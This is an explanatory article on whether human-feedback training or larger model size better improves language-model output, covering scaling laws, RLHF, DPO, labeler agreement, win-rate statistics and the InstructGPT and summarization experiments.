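# Human feedback training versus model size: which improves language model output more, and why

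## Two ways to improve a language model's output

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, chooses one, and repeats the process to write an answer, a summary or a story. Developers have two main ways to improve its output. They can make the model bigger and train it on more text, or they can collect people's judgments of which outputs are better and train the model on those. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two approaches in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They reported that people preferred the outputs of a model trained with human feedback that had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

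The small model had the same basic design as GPT-3 but, unlike GPT-3, had been trained on human feedback. The result was still surprising, because increasing model size had until then been the most dependable way to make progress in the field.

### Prediction and scale

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a list of 50,257. At each position the model computes a probability for every token on the list, given the tokens that came before, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these. Training on a text that a person wrote means adjusting the parameters so as to lower the imitation loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that text:

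imitation loss = −log p(text) = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + …]

The loss at a position is 0.69 if the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave that token a probability of one in a hundred (with natural logarithms, as throughout). Pretraining repeats the adjustment over a very large body of text and produces a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next token.

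A base model can encode a great deal of knowledge and still be a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" Instead of answering, a base model might continue the prompt with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since lists of questions are common in its training text.

Scaling a model means increasing its parameters, its training text, and the compute, or amount of arithmetic, that goes into training. What this reliably improves is prediction. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with as few as 768 and as many as 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss on unseen text fell along a smooth curve as each of the three quantities grew, so long as the other two were not holding it back. For the number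 of parameters N, the curve was

L(N) = (c / N)^0.076

where c is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Extending the curve from 1.3 billion parameters to 175 billion, a factor of about 135, gives a loss 31% lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, makes the same point in general terms: very large multiples of compute may buy only modest reductions in loss. But the reductions did keep coming, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve flattening at its upper end.

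Increasing model size improved more than loss. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models of increasing size, the largest of them GPT-3, and found that the bigger ones were better at picking up a new task from an instruction and a few examples in the prompt. GPT-3 was therefore not a weak baseline for comparison with human feedback training.

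It was, however, a lopsided model. Later work split the loss into a floor that no model can get below, a term that shrinks with parameters and a term that shrinks with training tokens D. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses this form:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Adding parameters does not change the last term. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) concluded from more than 400 training runs that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. The best ratio for a fixed compute budget was roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The paper's 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. GPT-3 had between one and two tokens per parameter, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The 31% above is therefore a generous estimate, and "a hundred times larger" refers only to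 the number of parameters.

### Preference training in three steps

Preference training uses judgments of which of two outputs is better. Ouyang and colleagues used the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF further trains a base model that has already learned by imitation.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labelers, whom the developer pays to write or judge outputs, write good answers to a set of prompts, and the base model trains further on these demonstrations. The loss is the same imitation loss as before, but it is usually computed only on the answer's tokens. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step, a tiny amount of text compared with a pretraining corpus. Pretraining and SFT are both imitation training because they both teach the model to give high probability to text that people wrote.

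In the second step the labelers choose instead of writing. Each one saw between four and nine outputs for the same prompt and ranked them, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. The developers then fit a reward model to these choices. They take the SFT model, remove the last layer, which produces token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that produces a single number, the score r of an output for a given prompt. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into a probability:

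P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward model's loss on a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the labeler actually made:

reward model loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores one summary at 1.5 and another at 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the scores imply a 73% chance that a labeler will prefer the first. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler prefers the first and 1.31 if the labeler prefers the second. In the second case, training pushes the scores together almost three times as hard as it pushes them apart in the first. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same results, since only the difference enters the formula. A score on its own therefore has no meaning until someone sets a zero point,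 and Ouyang and colleagues set theirs so that the labelers' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

The imitation loss and the reward model loss are both the negative logarithm of a probability, the first of what a person wrote and the second of what a person chose.

Reinforcement learning is the third step, and no labeler takes part in it. The language model in training, now called the policy, writes an output y for a prompt x, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes a small change to the parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The quantity it maximizes is the score less a charge, the KL penalty:

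R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the output, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the SFT model gave it, and β sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose an output scores 1.5 and is ten times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model. The logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.23 and the net reward is 1.27.

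*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters because a reward model only estimates what people would choose, and its estimates may be poor for outputs far from its training data.

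In the 2022 set-up, Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every size of policy, so the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on scores from a model several times its size. For their main models, which they named InstructGPT, they also added a term to the objective in the third step that rewarded the policy for giving high probability to text from the pretraining corpus, because RLHF alone had lowered performance on some public language tests.

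### Best-of-N and DPO

A reward model can also be used without reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes best-of-N sampling as the usual alternative. The language model writes N outputs for the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The language model's parameters don't change, but generating each answer takes N times as much compute.

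One can still measure how far this selection moves the outputs from what the model would otherwise have produced. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives an upper bound on the KL divergence:

KL ≤ log N − (N − 1) / N

For N = 16, the bound is about 1.8. Since it grows only with the logarithm of N, drawing many more samples moves the outputs only a little further. Best-of-N is also a useful baseline here because all its gains must come from outputs the model could already write.

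Direct preference optimization (DPO) goes the other way and does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result about the KL-penalized reward. The policy that maximizes it has an exact form:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy reweights the starting model's probabilities by the reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. When β is 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies an output's odds relative to another output by e^10, or about 22,000. But an output with zero probability under the starting model still has zero probability under the best policy.

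Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible output, which is hopeless in practice. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

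DPO loss = −log σ(β log [π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])

Training with DPO is ordinary supervised learning on pairs of outputs, with no sampling from the model. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as RLHF with PPO. Lambert reads later comparisons as slightly favoring reinforcement learning, and says DPO remains popular because it is so much simpler to run. For explaining the gap between feedback and size, the main lesson of DPO is that training on feedback requires the preference judgments but not reinforcement learning.

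### Where the method came from

Training on human feedback began before large language models, with agents that take actions. In Knox and Stone's TAMER system, from 2009, people rated an agent's actions as it performed them, and several groups worked on learning from rankings in the following years. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the approach to deep neural networks, in Atari games and simulations of walking robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. The researchers fitted a reward model to those choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, then used it to train the agent. They compared the model's scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts which of them will win. With about an hour of human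 time, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" argues for using human comparisons because people can recognize good behaviour in many tasks they could not demonstrate. For example, a person can't show a robot with a nonhuman body how to move its joints, but can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labelers chose the best of four outputs because early trials showed that people struggled to give consistent numerical scores. Training already included the KL penalty. In one task, labelers judged only whether a continuation had the right style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to train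 a model whose continuations people preferred to the original's 86% of the time. Summarization used 60,000 comparisons and went less well, because the models mostly copied whole sentences and the labelers tended to reward that.

Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarization in 2020 with larger models and closer supervision of the labelers, and Ouyang and colleagues extended human feedback training to instructions of every kind. Lambert writes that by 2026 the method had become one part of a longer process, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

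Four explanations could account for the gap between the small model and the large one. The imitation objective may be wrong, so that a larger model only gets better at something other than what people want from an answer. The demonstrations may be poor, since a model that imitates mediocre writing will produce more of it. A more sceptical explanation is that the judges favour long or polished outputs, whether or not they are better. Finally, scale may supply the abilities and feedback only select among them, in which case the small model won because most of the prompts required only abilities it already had.

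## How human judgments are turned into a measure of quality

The usual evidence that people prefer a model's output is its win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges choose that output over a fixed baseline. In OpenAI's summarization experiments, the judges were labelers and the main baseline was the reference summary, which a person had written for the dataset. Labelers' choices also trained the reward model that was used to train the policy. If labelers look for the wrong thing, training steers the policy toward it, and the policy still gets a high win rate because labelers judge the results too.

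### When labelers liked the wrong summaries

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used labelers' choices to train GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. The labelers preferred its summaries to the reference summaries for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. The researchers found this worrying because the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time from posts and 98% of the time from articles. A baseline that copied the first three sentences of the text did even better against the reference summaries (97% and 89%), and it also beat the trained model.

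The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Labelers who mainly checked for copying could work quickly because it is very easy to spot. This approach was somewhat reasonable, since copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries per model from each dataset and judged 26 and 29 of the copying model's summaries accurate, against 8 and 19 for a model fine-tuned on the reference summaries. They still concluded that the labelers had evaluated something other than the quality the model was meant to learn.

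They also measured how often two people picked the same output as the best of four. Two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time.

| Pair of judges | Happiest continuation of a story | Best summary of a Reddit post |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

On summaries, labelers agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, as we would expect if they were using the same shortcut. On the story task, they agreed with the researchers more often than with each other. The margins of error are too wide to conclude much from either difference, but both agreement rates clearly differ from the one in the bottom row.

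Quality control had not caught the problem. Scale AI, which supplied the labelers, tested them on items where several of its trusted labelers had agreed, so the test could not detect mistakes the trusted labelers shared. Labels were also added during training, so the reward model might have learned from a poor worker's choices before anyone noticed. An earlier version of the task, in which labelers rated outputs from 1 to 10, had been even harder to check. Labelers adjusted their scores as the model's outputs changed, and when most scores were 7s and 8s, they could get past the quality filter with simple strategies.

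### The repaired protocol

For their 2020 summarization experiments, Stiennon and colleagues collected judgments in large batches between rounds of training, which gave them time to check the work. They first did many comparisons themselves and discussed disagreements with a small group of labelers, then wrote instructions for everyone else. New labelers did paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They paid by the hour, so nobody earned more by hurrying.

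Before seeing the post, a labeler read two summaries and wrote down what each one seemed to mean. These "naive interpretations" exposed ambiguities that someone who already knows the story can easily miss. The labeler then compared the summaries on a 9-point scale, which recorded both the preferred summary and the labeler's confidence in that choice. The instructions were to consider first whether a summary captured the essence of the post, then whether it was clear and accurate, and to give less weight to concision and style. They included no fixed rule for trading one criterion against another.

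Labelers disagreed about such trade-offs. In one post, a woman whose mother had left when she was 14 worried about breaking down while shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary said she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she had not quite expressed. The other was entirely accurate but left out most of her situation. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

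The researchers ran two checks throughout the project. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labelers and show them where they disagreed. Most batches also included comparisons between the reference summaries and summaries from the same supervised model. Since neither source of summaries changed, a shift in the result would have meant that the labelers' standards were drifting. The result stayed about the same, within noise.

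A comparison shows which summary is better but gives no reason. For that, labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities, with written descriptions of what a 1, a 4 and a 7 meant:

- coverage: how much of the post's important information the summary contains
- accuracy: whether its statements match the post, with a maximum of 5 if it adds anything, however small, that is not there
- coherence: how easy it is to understand on its own
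- overall quality: how well it represents the post, all things considered

On a subset of comparisons between two summaries from the same supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (± 2), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (± 4). Chance agreement is 50%. A labeler could therefore substitute for a researcher about as well as another researcher could. Across the project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best on the easiest. In the evaluations behind the main results, it was 73%, both between labelers and researchers and among labelers. Researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time, so much of the disagreement must have come from one of them missing something.

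The 2019 and 2020 figures have different chance levels, so they are easier to compare as a percentage of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. For two researchers judging summaries, this was 48% in 2019 and 46% in 2020, so the task had not become easier. For a researcher and a labeler, it rose from 17% to 54%. The comparison is rough, and the summaries were different, but the increase is large and is in the agreement between researchers and labelers, which the new protocol was meant to improve.

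The 2020 labelers still rated the first three sentences of news articles higher than the reference summaries, 6.23 to 5.54 on the 7-point scale. This time the researchers examined the 20 cases with the widest gaps and found that 13 of the reference summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The references were "highlights" from news sites, often written for readers who had seen the headline. Some of the labelers' low opinion of reference summaries in 2019 may therefore have been deserved, at least for news.

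### InstructGPT's labelers

OpenAI's customers in 2022 asked its models for almost anything, not just summaries of posts. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after testing how well they recognized potentially harmful outputs and allowed for the preferences of different groups. The contractors ranked four to nine outputs at a time, so they had to read each prompt only once. But the pairs in one ranking are not independent, because a contractor who misunderstands the prompt may get most of them wrong.

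These labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (± 1.5), close to the figure for summaries despite the wider range of tasks. Ouyang and colleagues also recruited a second group, who had produced no training data and not taken the screening test. Members of this group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (± 1.3), and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. Ziegler and colleagues had warned that a model evaluated by the people who trained it may only have learned their quirks. The second group's results largely rule this out for individual quirks, but less so for tastes common to this kind of worker, because both groups came from the same two suppliers.

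Ouyang and colleagues chose the 175-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning as the fixed opponent because its quality was near the middle of the range. Against a very weak opponent, every model nearly always wins, so a large improvement may raise the win rate only from 95% to 98%. Against an equal opponent, the same improvement in log-odds would raise the win rate from 50% to 72%. Labelers also rated each output from 1 to 7 and answered specific questions, such as whether it attempted the right task, obeyed explicit limits and made up facts.

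### What noise does to a win rate

An agreement rate of 73% sounds low for a measuring instrument. How much damage it does depends on the kind of errors behind it. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that each labeler finds it with probability q, and that labelers err independently. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Setting this to 0.73 gives q = 0.84, so each labeler is right about 84% of the time. A model then wins a comparison in two ways: its output is better and the labeler sees it, or its output is worse and the labeler errs. If t is the share of comparisons in which its output really is better, then

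observed win rate = t·q + (1 − t)·(1 − q)

Stiennon and colleagues observed a win rate of 61% for their 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback. Solving for the true win rate, t, gives 66%. Errors of this kind move every win rate closer to 50% but cannot move it to the other side. Here they reduce the distance from 50% by about a third, from 16 percentage points to 11.

The same 73% agreement could also arise if all labelers agree on 46% of the comparisons and choose at random on the rest, which are too close to judge. An observed 61% would then mean that the model won 74% of the clear cases. Majority votes help test this explanation. If labelers choose at random on close cases, a majority of three would agree with researchers no more often than a single labeler does, whereas a majority would correct many independent errors. On training data where single labelers agreed with researchers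 72% of the time, Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority of three agreed 77% of the time, compared with the 78% predicted by the independent-error formula.

Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have been ordinary error, which more votes would remove. The researchers still usually bought only one judgment per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. Discarding the less reliable labelers' data did not improve the reward model. But the calculation applies only to errors that labelers make independently. If most of them share a preference for copied sentences or longer outputs, they will agree with each other more often, and q will look better than it is.

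### How many judgments a comparison needs

Even perfect labelers see only a sample of a model's outputs, so a win rate also has sampling error. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the standard formula for the number of judgments needed to tell a win rate from 50%:

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²)

Here δ is the distance of the true win rate from one half. The value of z₁ depends on the acceptable chance of seeing a difference between two equal models, and z₂ on the desired chance of detecting a real difference. For chances of 5% and 80%, they are 1.96 and 0.84. Detecting a win rate of 61% then takes about 160 judgments, while detecting one of 52% takes about 4,900, because n is proportional to 1/δ². Raising the chance of detection to 90% increases both judgment counts by about a third.

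Labeler errors increase the number of judgments a comparison needs. If errors shrink every win rate's distance from 50% to 0.68 of its true size, a comparison needs about 2.2 times as many judgments as it would with perfect labelers.

Lee applied the formula to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers to their own prompts. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 non-tied votes, the typical pair was far apart and needed only 26 votes. But six pairs (17.6%) were within ten percentage points of even, and a typical one needed about 500 votes for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. In a similar collection of votes on code, 41% of comparisons were that close. Lee argues that many studies reporting no difference between two models collected too few judgments to find one. If a pilot study of 50 judgments gives a win rate of 56%, confirming it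 would take about 730 judgments, so a study that stops at 500 and finds no difference has not shown that the models are equal.

Measuring quality is difficult partly because which model people prefer varies with the prompt. Lee proves that when the difference between two models is spread thinly over many kinds of prompt, no way of dividing votes among prompts does much better than sampling them in their natural proportions. Changing the prompts can help. Preferences varied about a third less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, a fixed set of structured tasks, than on Chatbot Arena, but the result holds for a narrower range of uses. The Reddit summaries also test a narrow range, while InstructGPT's customer prompts test a broad one.

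More votes also cannot remove an error that the votes share. A 90% chance of distinguishing a 55% win rate from an even split requires 1,051 independent judgments. Lee calculates that if every pair of judgments has a correlation of just 0.001, no number of judgments is enough. Lee found almost no correlation between Arena votes on the same prompt, but Arena has a very large pool of voters. Judgments from a team of 40 contractors who work from the same instructions may be more correlated.

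The main results comparing feedback with size are fairly unlikely to be due to chance. A few hundred judgments are enough to detect a gap of ten points or more. Finer claims, such as that two training methods are equally good, need much more data than most studies collect.

### From votes to one score per model

With more than a few models it becomes impractical to compare every pair. The 129 models in one release of Chatbot Arena's votes form 8,256 pairs. The site therefore fits the Bradley–Terry formula, the one behind reward models, to whole models instead of single outputs. Each model i gets one score s, and the difference between two scores gives the odds:

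log [P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)] = s(i) − s(j)

A computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Score differences add up, so the odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If B also beats C 60% of the time, the odds of A against C must be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69%, even if nobody has compared A with C.

The same step can be used to compare two models whose outputs were each judged against the same texts. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, the small model trained on human feedback won 61% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and a supervised model ten times as large won 43%. These percentages correspond to odds of 1.56 and 0.75 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.07, which implies that the small model would win 67% of direct comparisons with the large one.

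Such an inference seems to be inaccurate for closely related models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 won 64.7% of its 7,797 direct contests with the 8-billion-parameter version that did not end in a tie. Their results against the other models that both had faced implied only 60.3%. The direct figure has a standard error of only about half a percentage point.

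A given difference between two models' quality scores decides more of their comparisons when the models are similar. The economist Gérard Debreu described the reason in 1960, using two recordings of the same piece of music. Listeners compare near-copies on the few details that differ, so the slightly better one wins quite consistently. When they compare either recording with a different kind of music, personal taste matters much more. In statistical terms, an answer's appeal is its model's score plus a random part that depends on the prompt and the judge. Two models from one family tend to do well or badly with the same prompts and judges, so subtracting one answer's appeal from the other's cancels much of the random part.

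Bakshi and colleagues captured this with a multiplier k on the difference in scores, set at 1 for unrelated models:

log [P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)] = k · (s(i) − s(j))

The estimated multiplier k is 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes of model from one generation (95% interval 1.14 to 1.34) and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. If the random parts of unrelated models are independent, a k of 1.26 corresponds to a correlation of 0.37 between two sizes. The exact figure depends on how ties are counted, because ties are more common between related models. Counting each tie as half a win lowers k for sizes to 1.10. A smaller set of votes from 2025 also suggested a value above 1, but with less certainty.

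Correcting for this hardly changes the ranking of the models, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. The error is in the estimate of how often a model beats a related model, which is better measured with direct votes between the two. In simulations from the fitted model, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate to within 3 percentage points, while votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points however many were collected.

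The models in OpenAI's experiments shared a basic design and often their pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues plotted their models by win rate against one common opponent, so the order in their chart is more trustworthy than any head-to-head odds calculated from it. It isn't clear that the Arena correction applies to these experiments. Bakshi and colleagues also analyzed 177,467 comparisons released by Stiennon and colleagues. The multiplier for models of different sizes was 0.89 (0.81 to 0.98), so labelers distinguished between sizes slightly less sharply than the scores implied. For two outputs of the same policy, which reward models often learn from, the multiplier was 1.17. But it fell to 1.02 in the training portion of the data alone, and Bakshi and colleagues regard the question as open.

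The uncertainty has little effect on the 67% above. If we treat the two summarizers as different sizes of one model family, a multiplier of 0.89 would make it 66%, and the Arena's multiplier of 1.26 would make it 71%.

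## What the experiments comparing feedback with size found

OpenAI's first comparison of the two approaches used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million posts and kept 123,169 after removing duplicates, posts from forums outsiders would find hard to follow, and posts whose summaries had fewer than 24 or more than 48 tokens. About two thirds of the remaining posts were about relationships. The researchers set aside about 5% of the posts for testing.

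The researchers fine-tuned models of four sizes, from 1.3 billion to 13 billion parameters, to imitate the posters' own summaries. They then trained the models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on human preferences, using 64,832 comparisons that labelers made between summaries. Each of these models learned from a reward model of its own size. A feedback model therefore differed from the supervised model of the same size mainly in this extra stage, but it took thousands more hours of labelers' work. The researchers could not afford to spend as much on better demonstrations for the supervised models.

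### Reddit posts and news articles

In the study's main result, the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model beat the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for the 13-billion-parameter supervised model. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model beat them about 70% of the time, or about 65% after a correction for summary length, so a larger model still helped with feedback training.

The supervised models were fairly strong baselines. All the models chose the most probable token at every step, which the researchers had found to work best. When the researchers fine-tuned the 6.7-billion-parameter model on news summaries instead of Reddit ones, it slightly outscored the best systems of mid-2019 on an automatic measure. However, they had accidentally trained the supervised Reddit models with less precise numbers than the feedback models. They estimated that this lowered performance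 by less than a 20% increase in model size would have raised it, which is a small effect compared with that of a tenfold difference in size.

Labelers gave the larger feedback model's summaries a perfect overall rating, 7 out of 7, 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries. The feedback models scored higher on all four rated qualities, especially coverage. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for advice about his first date, a trip to the beach the next day. The supervised model's summary says that he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and wonders what to bring. The feedback model's summary says that it is his first date, it is tomorrow, they will cycle there and he is nervous.

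The researchers also gave the Reddit models news articles to summarize, without any further training. Labelers rated the overall quality of the results from 1 to 7:

| Training | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, with example news summaries in the prompt | 4.11 | 4.60 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries | 4.26 | 4.41 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and human feedback on Reddit summaries | 4.86 | 5.25 |

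The small feedback model again beat larger models trained without feedback. Going from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters raised the supervised model's rating by 0.15 and the feedback model's by 0.39, so size and feedback each seem to have increased the other's benefit here. Training a model to imitate Reddit summaries did little to improve its news summaries, and the larger supervised model did worse than the base model with examples in its prompt. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on news summaries received a rating of 5.40, only slightly above the feedback model, which had never trained on any. The news-trained model's summaries were also much longer, averaging 300 characters against 175, which makes the ratings hard to compare directly.

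### InstructGPT and its opponents

The customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected for InstructGPT were 46% requests for some kind of writing, 12% general questions, 11% requests for ideas and only 4% requests for summaries. The training data included about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, 33,000 for which labelers ranked outputs and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data.

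The researchers trained InstructGPT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and compared them with several versions of GPT-3:

- GPT-3 as it came from pretraining, which simply continued the customer's prompt.
- GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, a fixed text with examples that came before the customer's prompt and put the model into the habit of following instructions. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for good ones and kept the one whose outputs had the highest reward model score.
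- GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on the labelers' demonstrations (the SFT model). The researchers used the reward model to choose among versions of this one too, so the main imitation baseline had already benefited a little from preference data.
- GPT-3 after fine-tuning on about a million examples from FLAN or T0, two collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions.

In the best-known result, the 1.3-billion-parameter model beat a version of GPT-3 that had no fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues report that this also holds when GPT-3 has the few-shot prompt, but they do not claim that the small model beat the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. This matters for the comparison with size because a developer who could afford such a large model could easily afford 13,000 demonstrations too. In the 2020 summarization study, the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning,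 so the study's claim about feedback and size is stronger, although that model was only ten times larger.

Comparisons between models of the same size help to separate the effects of prompting, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time (± 3), but only 71% of the time (± 4) when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt. The odds in InstructGPT's favor fell from 5.7:1 to 2.4:1, so the prompt closed about half of the gap in log-odds without any change to the model.

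The effect of preference training is the easiest to isolate, because InstructGPT started from the SFT model. It won 73.4% (± 2) of comparisons with that model. The effect of supervised fine-tuning is harder to isolate, but the FLAN and T0 models give some idea of it. Labelers rated them about as highly as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, and they won only 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons with the SFT model. Training on demonstrations for 13,000 prompts of the kind customers send therefore improved ratings more than training on a million examples of other tasks. Overall, Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 did worst, and that a few-shot prompt, supervised fine-tuning and preference training each brought a clear improvement on the step before.

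Chaining these win rates gives unreliable estimates of the size of each improvement. InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78% of the time and the SFT model 73.4% of the time, which would imply that the SFT model beats FLAN 56% of the time, but the measured figure was about 70%. The same calculation would put GPT-3 with its few-shot prompt slightly ahead of the SFT model, which contradicts the order the researchers reported.

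The prompts may also have favoured InstructGPT. Customers had written most of them for an earlier version of InstructGPT, which was trained to follow instructions, while GPT-3 users had learned to write text for the model to continue. When the researchers repeated the evaluation with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, the results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

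Preference training took little compute compared with pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to the work of a computer that performs 10^15 operations a second for a whole day. Supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model took another 4.9, and training it with human feedback took 60, so together they added less than 2%. These figures leave out the labelers' time, and the added training still depends on pretraining. But they support the researchers' conclusion that, at the time, money spent on feedback improved their customers' results more than the same money spent on making the model larger.

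### A large model with examples in its prompt

Because the prompt made so much difference to GPT-3, comparisons that give the base model no examples may exaggerate the benefit of further training. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) tested this with ten models in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*. For 100 articles from each of two news datasets, three crowdworkers rated each summary's coherence and relevance from 1 to 5 and judged whether it was faithful to the article.

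Given an article and an instruction to summarize it, but no examples, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 often failed to follow the instruction and wrote something irrelevant. For instance, after summarizing an article about an expensive handbag, it added a question about the article's main idea. An instruction-tuned model about 500 times smaller, with about 350 million parameters, did better on every measure. Zhang and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning, not size, was the key to summarizing without examples.

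Five examples in the prompt changed the order. The average relevance ratings were:

| Model | CNN/Daily Mail, no examples | CNN/Daily Mail, five examples | XSum, no examples | XSum, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 3.50 | 4.34 | 3.52 | 4.03 |
| Instruction-tuned, 350 million | 4.26 | 4.07 | 3.87 | 3.07 |
| Instruction-tuned, 175 billion | 4.60 | 4.49 | 4.28 | 4.33 |

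The examples helped GPT-3 and hurt the small model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the harm to the quality of the examples, which were the datasets' own reference summaries and which the workers rated lower than most of the models' output. A fairer comparison uses GPT-3 with examples and the small model without them. GPT-3 then scores slightly higher in relevance, 4.34 to 4.26 on one dataset and 4.03 to 3.87 on the other. More of its summaries are faithful on the first dataset (99% to 88%), but fewer are on the second (69% to 81%).

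The tiny tuned model performed roughly as well as a huge one given five examples, which is still impressive for its size but no longer clearly better. Among the tuned models, relevance on CNN/Daily Mail rose from 4.26 at 350 million parameters to 4.59 at 6.7 billion, then stayed level up to 175 billion.

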